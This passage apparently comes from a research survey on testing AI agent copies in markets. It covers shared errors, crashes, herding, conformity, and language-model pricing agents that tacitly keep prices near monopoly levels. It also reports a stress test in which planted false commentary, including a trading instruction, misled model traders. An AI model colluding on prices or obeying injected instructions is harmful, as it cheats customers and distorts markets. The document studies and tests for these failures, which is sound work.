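This figure compares different models, and copies of one model should be more alike because they also share that model's peculiarities. But averaging five answers removes some of the randomness that would make two individual copies differ. The link with capability is also less certain than it appears from the statistics, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

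Copies can have correlated remainders without sharing a mistake. The split accounts only for mispricing, so a sensible reaction to an analyst's view counts as part of the remainder. More capable models may agree more because they all interpret the analysts correctly. As with agreement rates, a tester should check whether the correlation remains when the baseline includes the other information in the scenario.

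### Accurate signals and false commentary

In Ross and colleagues' simulations, which used three models and five seeds per set-up, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of model traders rose. When all the traders were models, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more aggressively on mispricing had smaller errors, although three models are too few to establish a rule. Some improvement was almost certain in this design, because traders with an estimate of the value replaced traders who had none. The test provides little evidence about what happens when copies replace well-informed people.

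In a second test, every model trader read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. The neutral version mixed good and bad news. In the false version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high. After the first jump, for example, the true value is 120, but the commentary implies a value of about 92 to 96. If the price is still 100, traders that accept the commentary will sell when they should buy.

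When the commentary was neutral, markets with model traders tracked the true value better than a market of noise traders alone. When the commentary was false, the error grew with the share of model traders and reached five to seven times the noise-only level when all traders were models. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

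Ross and colleagues used only three seeds per set-up here. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models could be. A bigger problem is that the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test measured the agents' obedience to instructions as well as their judgement about the news.

The experiment also had no version in which different traders read different false stories. If half of them had read that the estimate was too low, many of the errors might have cancelled out. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the traders being wrong and how much from their being wrong in the same direction. A tester could add this version with little extra work, along with one that makes the same false claim but gives no trading advice.

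Volatility rose with the share of model traders even under neutral commentary. Some of this increase is harmless, because a price that tracks sudden changes in value has to move more than one that does not. A tester should therefore report tracking error and volatility together.

### When risk limits do the selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings. The agents follow written rules with random inputs and are not language models. They trade 20 shares, whose underlying returns Kohli drew from real US prices between 1990 and 2022. Each agent's opinions combine a part common to all AI providers, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client. The agents also expect recent returns to continue.

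For a very large number of clients, the effective number of deciders is

1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from the individual client, c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers, and H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. Kohli set h at 0.4 and c at 0.48. H was 0.66, based on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage. The result is 1 / (0.6 × 0.823), or about 2.0. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the result would be only 3.5.

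This does not independently confirm the 2.1 above, because Kohli took c from Ross and colleagues. It also depends heavily on h. If 80% of the variation came from the individual client, there would be about six effective deciders.

Kohli then measured how far the agents' own trades pushed down the whole market, using the five-day fall exceeded in only 1% of periods. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Having fewer providers did not make the fall larger. When agents with strong opinions managed 5% of the market, it was 2.05% if their opinions were independent and 1.44% if they all used one provider.

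Opinions in this model mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells others, so agents with similar opinions crowd into the same shares without much effect on the whole market. For the whole market to fall, many agents have to reduce their holdings together, and automatic risk limits make them do that. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility goes above a target. Three in ten halve their holdings after their portfolio falls 15% from its peak (a drawdown cut). The agents all estimate volatility in the same way, so many of them sell on the same days. Clients are also more likely to consult their agents after a large price move.

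Kohli compared these agents with an automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. Severe falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the agents as with the adviser. The estimate is rough. With 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

The danger was greatest in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the 39.7% fall deepened by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, the low point was 1.5 points higher than without agents, because they sold early and started buying back before the bottom. Ordinary volatility was almost no use as a warning, since it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

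In Kohli's model, a price fall does not grow without limit, as it can in the simple model of portfolio insurance, where every extra sale has the same effect on the price. Price impact grows with the square root of the selling that the market has not yet absorbed, so twice as much selling has only 1.4 times the effect. The agents' orders also have a daily cap. When impact was instead proportional to sales and every agent had risk limits, the severe fall grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' market share rose from 5% to 20%. Even then, Kohli estimated the feedback factor (g in the earlier model) at only 0.06, so most of the growth came from the amount the agents sold at once.

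To predict severe falls, Kohli built a fragility index from the market's volatility, the price impact of trades and the typical size of the agents' combined daily orders, with an adjustment for feedback. Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings, calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict the severe fall in the second half. The table shows the results for 80 markets that Kohli had not used to fit the predictions.

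| Measure from the first half | Variation in later severe falls that it explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without the feedback adjustment | 56% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation between agents' opinions | 12% |
| Concentration of providers | None |

Counting providers would therefore have revealed nothing about the risk of a market-wide fall in these simulations. But the index has so far worked only in markets with the same type of price rule that Kohli used to design it. The model also has no traders who anticipate the agents' sales and buy afterwards, or sell ahead of them as some traders did in 1987.

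### What each simulation assumes

| | Ross and colleagues | Kohli |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Copies of one language model, plus noise traders | Rules with random opinions, divided among several providers |
| Assets | One, with a known true value | 20 shares and cash |
| What agents share | An estimate of the value, commentary and starting portfolios | Part of their opinions, past prices and a method of estimating volatility |
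| Automatic risk limits | None | Volatility targets and drawdown cuts |
| Effect of orders on the price | Proportional to net orders | Grows with the square root of unabsorbed orders |
| Measure of harm | Distance from the true value | Severe falls caused by the agents' trades |
| Main cause of harm | False commentary that every agent reads | Risk limits that trigger sales together |

The number of assets explains much of the difference. With only one asset, a shared pessimistic opinion always becomes selling pressure on the whole market, while with 20 stocks it may only move money between them. Real agents could be pessimistic about the whole market, and Kohli's main results provide little evidence about that case.

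Kohli separately tested the effect of five days of false information that made agents expect lower returns. When the information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% at its worst with today's consumer market shares and 1.3% with ten equal providers. When it reached only one provider, the fall was 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% if it served 10%. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' claim that a false signal shared by all the agents does harm whichever models they use. Having many providers limits the damage only when the fault affects just one of them.

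Kohli's main result also does not mean that sameness is harmless. A risk limit that thousands of agents apply in the same way is part of their shared policy, even if ordinary code enforces it without a language model. An assessor should test the complete agent, including its risk limits and the code that places its orders.

Neither simulation combines language models, several assets and automatic risk limits. Agents that disagree in calm markets might also become more alike in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, propose comparing groups of agents that have equally similar forecasts but differ in how similar their internal descriptions of the market are. They expect groups with more similar descriptions to be less stable under stress, but this is still a hypothesis.

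### Model traders that do not follow the crowd

Human traders imitate one another, and language models may do so less. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The traders act one after another and see all earlier trades. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader also gets a private signal, white or blue, that indicates the correct value 70% of the time.

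In the simplest version, a trader should always follow its own signal. The price starts at 50. If the first trader sees white, the good signal, the asset is worth 70 on average, so the trader buys and the market maker raises the price to 70. If the second trader sees blue, the two signals cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70. Copying the first trader would be a mistake because the price already reflects the first trader's information.

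Hansen and Lee used four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Across the versions of the experiment, the models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their own signal because of other trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

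In another version, the market maker is slow to adjust the price, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The models often missed these opportunities. When Hansen and Lee told them when following the crowd would be profitable, they did it more, though still not readily. A firm that tells its trading agents to maximise profit could therefore make them follow the crowd more often. Labels also affected the models, which behaved normally when green meant good news and red meant bad, but rarely traded sensibly when the researchers swapped the colours. A confusing label in a shared data feed might mislead many copies at once.

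Newer models may trade more like people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 leading models traded in an auction. They reproduced well-known patterns of human investor behaviour, which measurably affected price stability. The experiment's design differed from Hansen and Lee's, so it does not show that models have become more likely to follow a crowd.

Even agents that never imitate one another can all sell at once. Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow others, and they leave the risk of many traders using the same model to other research. In their experiment, each trader's signal had its own errors, so traders who followed their signals often made different choices. Copies that all read the same news feed have the same information, so relying on it makes them trade alike, as happened with the false commentary. The Federal Reserve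 result is good evidence against crashes caused by copies following one another's trades, but it does not rule out crashes caused by shared information or shared risk limits.

### What happens to trading when ChatGPT goes down

Trading records do not show which orders followed advice from an AI system, but researchers can use outages to look for the effects of that advice. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. For each stock, the study compares five-minute periods during an outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

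| During outages | Change |
|---|---|
| Volume traded by individual investors | −5.6% |
| Number of their trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact of trades | −15% |
| Volatility from company-specific movements | −12.1% |
| Volatility from market-wide movements | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during outages, when the strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of the variation in returns, compared with 17.0% at other times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes individual investors' beliefs more alike, so that errors that would have cancelled out move the whole market instead. Prices tended to recover within days after individual investors sold heavily, and this pattern was weaker during outages. That would fit a shared overreaction, but prices did not similarly reverse after heavy buying.

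The most direct evidence that ChatGPT sends investors to the same side of the market would be a smaller imbalance between their purchases and sales during outages. The imbalance was instead slightly larger, though the difference could be due to chance. But the balance varied more from moment to moment during outages, which Xiaoxue He interprets as a sign that ChatGPT normally makes trading more coordinated. Although the sample has almost 1.6 million observations, the evidence on market-wide volatility comes from only 21 events, because a market-wide movement affects all stocks together.

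Another study of outages draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to SMU (Singapore Management University), its accounting professor Cheng and two co-authors studied eight major outages and found that ChatGPT use improved market efficiency, because AI can process more information faster. They also saw price impact and volatility fall during outages, but attributed this to fewer people trading on useful information. The same fall can therefore result from either fewer shared mistakes or less informed trading.

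An outage can show what changes when people suddenly lose access to a tool, as long as its timing is unrelated to the market. That seems likely here, because OpenAI gave technical causes for 11 of the 21 outages and no other kind of cause for the rest. But the investors consulted a chatbot and then made their own decisions, and agents that trade by themselves might behave differently. The studies also don't show whether investors received similar answers or just asked about the same stocks. Some may have switched to another chatbot, which would make ChatGPT's effect look smaller. A short outage also reveals little about lasting similarities between portfolios, because it does not undo the ones people built with ChatGPT's help in earlier months.

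Another limit is that outages of AI services can't show whether trading programs written with AI act alike, because finished programs keep running when the service stops. *AIDA* (2026) describes how outages affected programs that profit from the order of transactions on a blockchain, for example by buying just before someone else's large purchase. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell to 67% of its usual level, which is evidence that developers rely on AI to write them. Programs already in use kept trading as before.

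Herding also occurs without AI copies, so finding it in trading data doesn't prove that copies of an AI agent caused it. *Sophisticated traders both fuel and calm the cryptocurrency herd* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of 62 cryptocurrencies and more than 112 million trades, in which sophisticated traders sometimes strengthened herding and sometimes weakened it. Herding was strongest in calm, sluggish markets, so a study that looks only at crashes may miss much of it.

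Records that link each investor's questions and the AI's answers to later trades would be more informative. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses such records from a US investment platform whose assistant runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant shifted investment from individual stocks towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points, which left investors better diversified. Such a shift can make each investor safer, but it probably also makes their portfolios more alike. With the time of each answer and trade, researchers could also check whether people who received the same advice acted on it at the same moment.

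## Testing whether pricing agents keep prices high without agreeing to

Copies that set prices for competing sellers can do harm even in a calm market, through tacit collusion. This happens when no seller cuts its price because each expects the others to react. Competition law typically targets only explicit agreements. To test for tacit collusion, researchers let agents set prices in a simulated market for hundreds of rounds. They compare the results with two benchmarks, which they can calculate exactly because they designed the market.

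### The market and its benchmarks

Experiments with language models have mostly reused a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers choose their prices at the same time in each round, and each unit costs them 1 to make. The cheaper seller sells more but does not win every customer, because the products differ a little. Some customers buy nothing if both prices are high. With 100 potential customers, seller 1 sells

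units = 100 × w(p₁) / (w(p₁) + w(p₂) + 1), where w(p) = e^(8 − 4p)

and earns p₁ − 1 on each unit.

The competitive price in this market is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The usual score shows where the sellers' profit lies between these two cases:

profit index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

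| Both sellers charge | Profit of each | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.29 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 27.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.80 | 32.66 | 0.90 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 1 |
| 2.31 | 24.01 | 0.15 |

Some researchers put prices into the same formula instead of profits. At a price of 1.80, this price index is only 0.72, because sellers lose little profit by charging slightly less than a monopolist. At 2.31, the price index is well above 1, although the sellers earn hardly more than under competition. A tester should report both indices to show what customers pay and whether the sellers benefit.

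### How patient a seller has to be

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, and seller 1 considers undercutting. Its best single cut is to about 1.66, which earns it 41.2 in that round, a gain of 7.4. If seller 2 responds by permanently charging the competitive price, seller 1 earns 22.29 instead of 33.75 in every later round, a loss of 11.5 each time.

Whether the cut pays depends on the seller's patience, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. The later losses are worth 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting does not pay if

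δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29) = 0.39

If seller 2 punishes for only one round, charging the competitive price and then returning to the high one, a δ of 0.65 is enough. Real firms that change prices often easily pass both this threshold and the one for permanent punishment. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a firm that sets prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997.

Seller 2 must also notice the cut to punish it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold for a rival that notices only some cuts. With the numbers above, a seller whose rival notices one cut in ten needs a δ of 0.87.

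This calculation shows that threats can keep prices high, but someone has to run the agents to find out whether any particular agent will make or believe such threats.

### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns from its own results. The program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices from recent rounds. After each round, it updates one entry:

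new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random.

Nobody told these programs to collude, and they could not exchange messages. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times, and the programs typically arrived at prices somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The effect was weaker but still substantial with three or four sellers.

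Critics doubted that this could happen outside a simulation. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. Competitors can also exploit such programs easily. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), later research found that the outcome depends on how the programs explore, what their settings are and how similar they are.

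### Two language models with almost the same instructions

Language models don't need the long training because they already have general knowledge about prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, along with its cost per unit and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It did not see the demand formula. The instructions did not identify the competitor as a program, let alone a copy, so the agents had no reason to assume that the other seller would think as they did.

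Fish and colleagues told the agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or price wars. They wrote two versions of the instructions that differed only in a few lines. In the first, they told the agent to explore pricing strategies but avoid anything that undermines profit. In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive exploration and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

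Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the second version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, a profit index of 0.55. With the first version, prices were higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The agents with the first version already had the information that the second one spelled out. When the researchers asked them whether pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales, they consistently said yes.

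Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated, when one seller had a better product, and when the two agents had different versions of the instructions. In these mixed pairs, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more.

Telling the agents to value early profits more also had little effect on prices, which averaged 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it. This is not very surprising, because a seller that mildly prefers early profits still has a δ far above 0.39.

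GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved similarly. In 21 runs with the first version of the instructions, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, which gives a profit index of 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would have earned 32.5 each, so the agents' prices must have differed a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs.

Fish and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid, so competition should have driven the bids up to the item's full value. The agents' profit averaged 11.5% of that value when they were told that low bids mean low payments, and 0.6% when they were told that high bids win more often.

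### Whether fear of a price war raises prices

The phrase "price war" appeared in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with one sentence, such as a warning that drastic price drops could lead to a price war. They then let the agent choose its price again.

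Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. When the researchers instead inserted sentences in favour of undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. So the agents' concern about price wars raised their prices. The effect is small compared with the 0.22 by which agents with the second version of the instructions exceeded the competitive price. However, the effect of one sentence on one decision may understate the effect of the concern over a whole run.

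Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other's prices. When a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the first version of the instructions charged about 0.010 less in the next round, and an agent with the second version about 0.002 less. The researchers interpret this as a pattern of rewards and punishments.

Responses of this size would be too weak to deter a seller from undercutting. In the worked example, cutting the price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains the seller 7.4. If the rival responds and recovers at the rates measured for the first version, the seller later loses only about 2.6. The measured rates are averages over ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond more strongly to a large cut. So the rates don't show whether the threat that kept these prices high was real or imagined.

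### Whether the sellers have to be alike

High prices are easiest to keep up when two agents have the same model, goal and data. Keppo and colleagues changed these one at a time, using a small open-weight version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt gave the agent's patience as a number, δ, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one, so that only the current round counted. A run ended once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs.

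| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one of which cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
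| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

The 22% increase takes the price most of the way to the monopoly level, which is only 31% above the competitive price. At 1.80, the sellers earn about 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

The pairs with unequal patience or unequal data still consisted of copies of one model, so copies that work for different firms may compete much harder than two identically configured copies in a laboratory. Different models can also keep prices high, since the prices of the larger and smaller models were almost as high as those of two copies. Both are compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, however, so this result is weak evidence about agents from unrelated vendors. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model set a steady price and the smaller one gradually followed it.

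Punishment does not fully explain these results. In Keppo and colleagues' theory, one impatient seller rules out high prices, because no future loss can deter it. Yet prices in the pair that included such a seller were 10% above the competitive level. Runs also ended soon after prices settled, so the experiment doesn't show how long those prices would have lasted.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, running each pair five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, a patient and an impatient agent charged 36% more, and a pair with unequal data charged 42% more. Unequal sellers again charged less than equal ones, but this time all the prices were high. An assessor should therefore not rely on differences between sellers to keep prices low.

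More sellers made it harder to keep prices up, but the effect was smaller than the published figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, and the last column uses that lower price.

| Patient agents | Price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
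|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Five agents never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. The 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round, and even that is 15% above the competitive price. Three agents charged 2.00, exactly what a monopolist that owned all three would have charged, but copies might choose 2.00 only because it is a round number.

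Evidence from real markets is scarce. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors (2024), which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the idea that high prices depend on sellers reacting to each other, since a station that raised its price alone would lose customers to the others. The study does not show that the stations must use the same algorithm for margins to rise.

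### The same model can compete or keep prices high

The information an agent receives can matter more than which model it runs. Bichler and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the two-seller market with different software around it. They began with a set-up much like that of Fish and colleagues, in which each agent saw a list of the previous 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and chose one price per round. They then changed one or more of its parts and ran each variant five times. The table gives the price index over the final 100 rounds, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

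| What the researchers changed | Price index |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 |
| The agent picks from 21 fixed prices | 1.09 |
| The agent gives a probability for each of the 21 prices, and software draws one | 1.07 |
| The agent sees a summary of the results at each price instead of the list of rounds | 0.53 |
| The agent does not see its rival's prices | 0.56 |
| Summary, and no rival prices | 0.31 |
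| Summary, no rival prices, and probabilities | 0.24 |
| The same, with a new decision only every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

The form of the answer made little difference by itself. Prices fell when the agents lost information that would let them follow each other, and fell most when they lost both kinds. Hiding the rival's prices had an inconsistent effect, with results from about 0.25 to 0.93. Shortening the list of past rounds did not lower prices. Agents that picked from the fixed prices and saw only five past rounds had an index of 1.13.

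Bichler and colleagues checked whether the low prices came from competition or from confusion. They calculated how much the two sellers together could have gained if each had switched to its best price for one round. The gain was about 14 to 18 in the set-ups where prices stayed high but only about 1 to 3 in those with the lowest prices, so the agents in the low-price set-ups were close to the competitive equilibrium. These agents also adjusted their prices until the end, while agents in most of the high-price set-ups kept repeating one price.

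The contrast was just as large in a harsher market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller and economists usually expect prices to fall almost to cost. Customers got 15% of the total benefit from trade when the agents saw the full list and their rival's prices. They got 95% when the agents saw summaries without rival prices and chose probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds.

Two copies with different set-ups can also keep prices high. In one run in this harsher market, an agent with the full list held its price at the ceiling for the last 100 rounds. A second agent, which chose probabilities from a summary but could see its rival's price, matched the ceiling two thirds of the time. In the other rounds it charged one step less and won every customer. The second agent collected 66% of the profit, and customers still paid close to the maximum. A single run shows only that this pattern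 is possible.

As with trading agents, the tester therefore has to test the complete agent, which here includes its history format, visible data, notes and decision timing. The tester should pair the agent with an exact duplicate and also with copies that have the goals and data of other likely users.

### Reaction, shared habit or failed learning

High prices among copies can arise because the agents react to one another and each finds undercutting unprofitable. They can also arise from a shared habit, just as most copies named 7 or 42 when asked for any number, or because the agents failed to find the most profitable prices. Customers pay too much in all three cases, but prices kept high by habit or mistake are less durable, because a competitor can profit by undercutting them. When the agents react to one another, their reactions remove that profit.

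Calvano and colleagues do not accept high prices alone as proof of collusion, with good reason. They cite an experiment in which Q-learning programs with no memory or foresight restricted their output, which raises prices, even more than programs with both. Without memory, the programs could not have punished rivals. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) add in *Algorithmic collusion* that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design.

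Bichler and colleagues let seven standard learning algorithms compete in pairs for 10 million rounds in the market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price. But when two copies of an algorithm called UCB competed, their price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling. UCB learns only from its own profits, ignoring the rival's price, and adds a bonus to its estimates for options it has rarely tried. The price may have stayed high because the two copies tried the same prices at the same times, so neither learned what it could earn by undercutting the other.

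The GPT-5-mini results of Keppo and colleagues also look more like poor pricing than skilful collusion. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. If both charged that price, their profit index would be only 0.15. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although either could have more than tripled its profit by charging about 1.33. The DeepSeek results are more convincing evidence of collusion, because the impatient pair charged almost exactly the competitive price.

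The agents' written reasoning can offer evidence of why prices stay high, but not proof. Bichler and colleagues found remarks about the rival in 98% of their agents' notes when the agents saw the full list of rounds, and in 6% or less when they saw summaries without rival prices. But they also cite research in which reasoning models reached collusive prices without showing any apparent collusion in their written reasoning. The tests in the next table therefore rely on behaviour instead.

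| Test | Mutual reaction | Shared habit | Failed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rival with a program that always charges the monopoly price | The agent undercuts to about 1.66 | The agent keeps its price high | The agent misses the best price |
| Tell both agents that only the current round counts, and hide past prices | Prices fall to about 1.47 | Prices stay high | Prices may settle anywhere |
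| Force one agent to cut its price for a round | The other cuts its price too, then prices recover | The other hardly responds, and the cut pays | The response follows no useful pattern |
| Multiply all costs and prices by 3.2 | The price index stays about the same | Prices may move to a new round number | The index may change |

The first test compares an agent's prices against a rival that cannot respond with its prices against a copy of itself. It needs no access to the model's workings, and Bichler and colleagues have in effect run it. When Gemini 3 Flash faced a program that always charged about the monopoly price, its average price index was 0.44, close to the most profitable reply of about 0.43. When two copies of the model faced each other, their averages were 1.11 and 0.91. The model undercut the rival that could not respond but kept its price high against the one that could, so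 it was not simply pricing high against every rival. This evidence comes from three runs of each pairing, all in the set-up with the full list of rounds. Another model, or the same model with different software, would need its own test.

Fish and colleagues included the change of units in their main experiment, running it with all amounts multiplied by 1, 3.2 or 10. The same change would help show whether the three agents that charged exactly 2.00 had found the monopoly price or just tended to pick that number.

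The most direct test of mutual reaction is to force one agent to cut its price. The tester waits until prices have settled, saves the state of the run and continues it in two ways, once unchanged and once with one agent's price lowered for a single round, for example from 1.92 to 1.66. Comparing that agent's profit in the two continuations shows whether the cut was profitable. If the agent later loses more than the 7.4 it initially gained, the other agent's reaction is strong enough to protect the high price. Because language models sample their answers, the tester has to repeat both continuations many times and compare the averages.

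## Testing copies that can see one another's choices

A pricing agent usually watches a few rivals, but some other agents can see what many others have chosen. A shopping agent may read a bestseller list, a trading agent sees orders come in, and an agent on a social network sees which posts have the most votes. Copies often make the same choice without any contact, and seeing others' choices can also pull them towards the most popular option. A tester can measure this pull on a single copy by showing it different majorities and recording what it picks.

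### Measuring the pull of a majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ran this test on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. The prompt listed an agent's "friends" under random names, each with the option that friend supported, and asked which option the agent wanted to support. Nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. Models favour some labels, such as "Yes" over "No", so the researchers used meaningless letters for the options and swapped them at random.

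Let m be the lead of one option, meaning the number of agents for it minus the number against, divided by the size of the group. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives m = 1. For nearly all the models, the chance of picking that option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(bm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number b is the strength of the pull. At b = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very high b it always joins the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, as it leaned slightly against small majorities.

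Solving the formula for b gives b = atanh(2P − 1)/m. If a copy sees a 60–40 split and joins the majority in 75% of calls, b is atanh(0.5)/0.2, or about 2.7. The tester should check that several splits give similar values of b.

### When a small lead grows

De Marzo and colleagues tested how a group behaves by starting with the agents' choices evenly split, then repeatedly letting one random agent see all the others' choices and choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

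A majority's lead tends to shrink if b is below 1 and grow if b is above 1. For example, if chance has produced a 60–40 split, the next agent joins the majority with a probability of 55% when b = 0.5 and 65% when b = 1.5.

A growing lead levels off where m = tanh(bm). For b = 1.5, starting from m = 0.2 and putting each result back into the formula gives 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and so on, up to about 0.86, where 93% of the agents support one of the two options.

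Unanimity requires a stronger pull. When nearly all agents agree, each one still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2b), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2b) dissenters. That number falls below one when b exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

| Strength of the pull | What the group does |
|---|---|
| b below 1 | Hovers around an even split |
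| b between 1 and ½ log N | Keeps a lasting majority with some dissenters |
| b above ½ log N | Soon becomes unanimous |

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in none. For most models, the pull weakened as groups grew. It dropped to ½ log N at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still well above ½ log N at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

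These limits apply to unanimity, but a crowd can be harmful without being unanimous. At its limit of 30 agents, Llama has a b of about 1.7, at which about 96% of the group still chooses the same option. A tester worried about crowding should look for the larger group size at which b falls below 1.

### Newer models have no such limit

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the test on six models, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Those two followed even slight majorities almost perfectly at every group size. DeepSeek's chat model had a weaker pull of about 1.9, but the pull did not weaken in larger groups. By the formula, a pull of that strength would put 97% of a group of any size on one option.

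GPT-4o's pull toward the majority did weaken as the group grew, but this stopped when Itkin added the total for each option to the prompt. GPT-4o could also tell which option was more common in a long list when that was the only question. It could apparently count, but did not do so reliably when choosing. Shops and social networks usually display totals, so the group-size limits measured with lists of names probably don't apply there.

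Itkin's own limits for the older models are much higher, at about 900 for GPT-4o, partly because they mark where b falls to 1. Itkin does not claim these values are precise.

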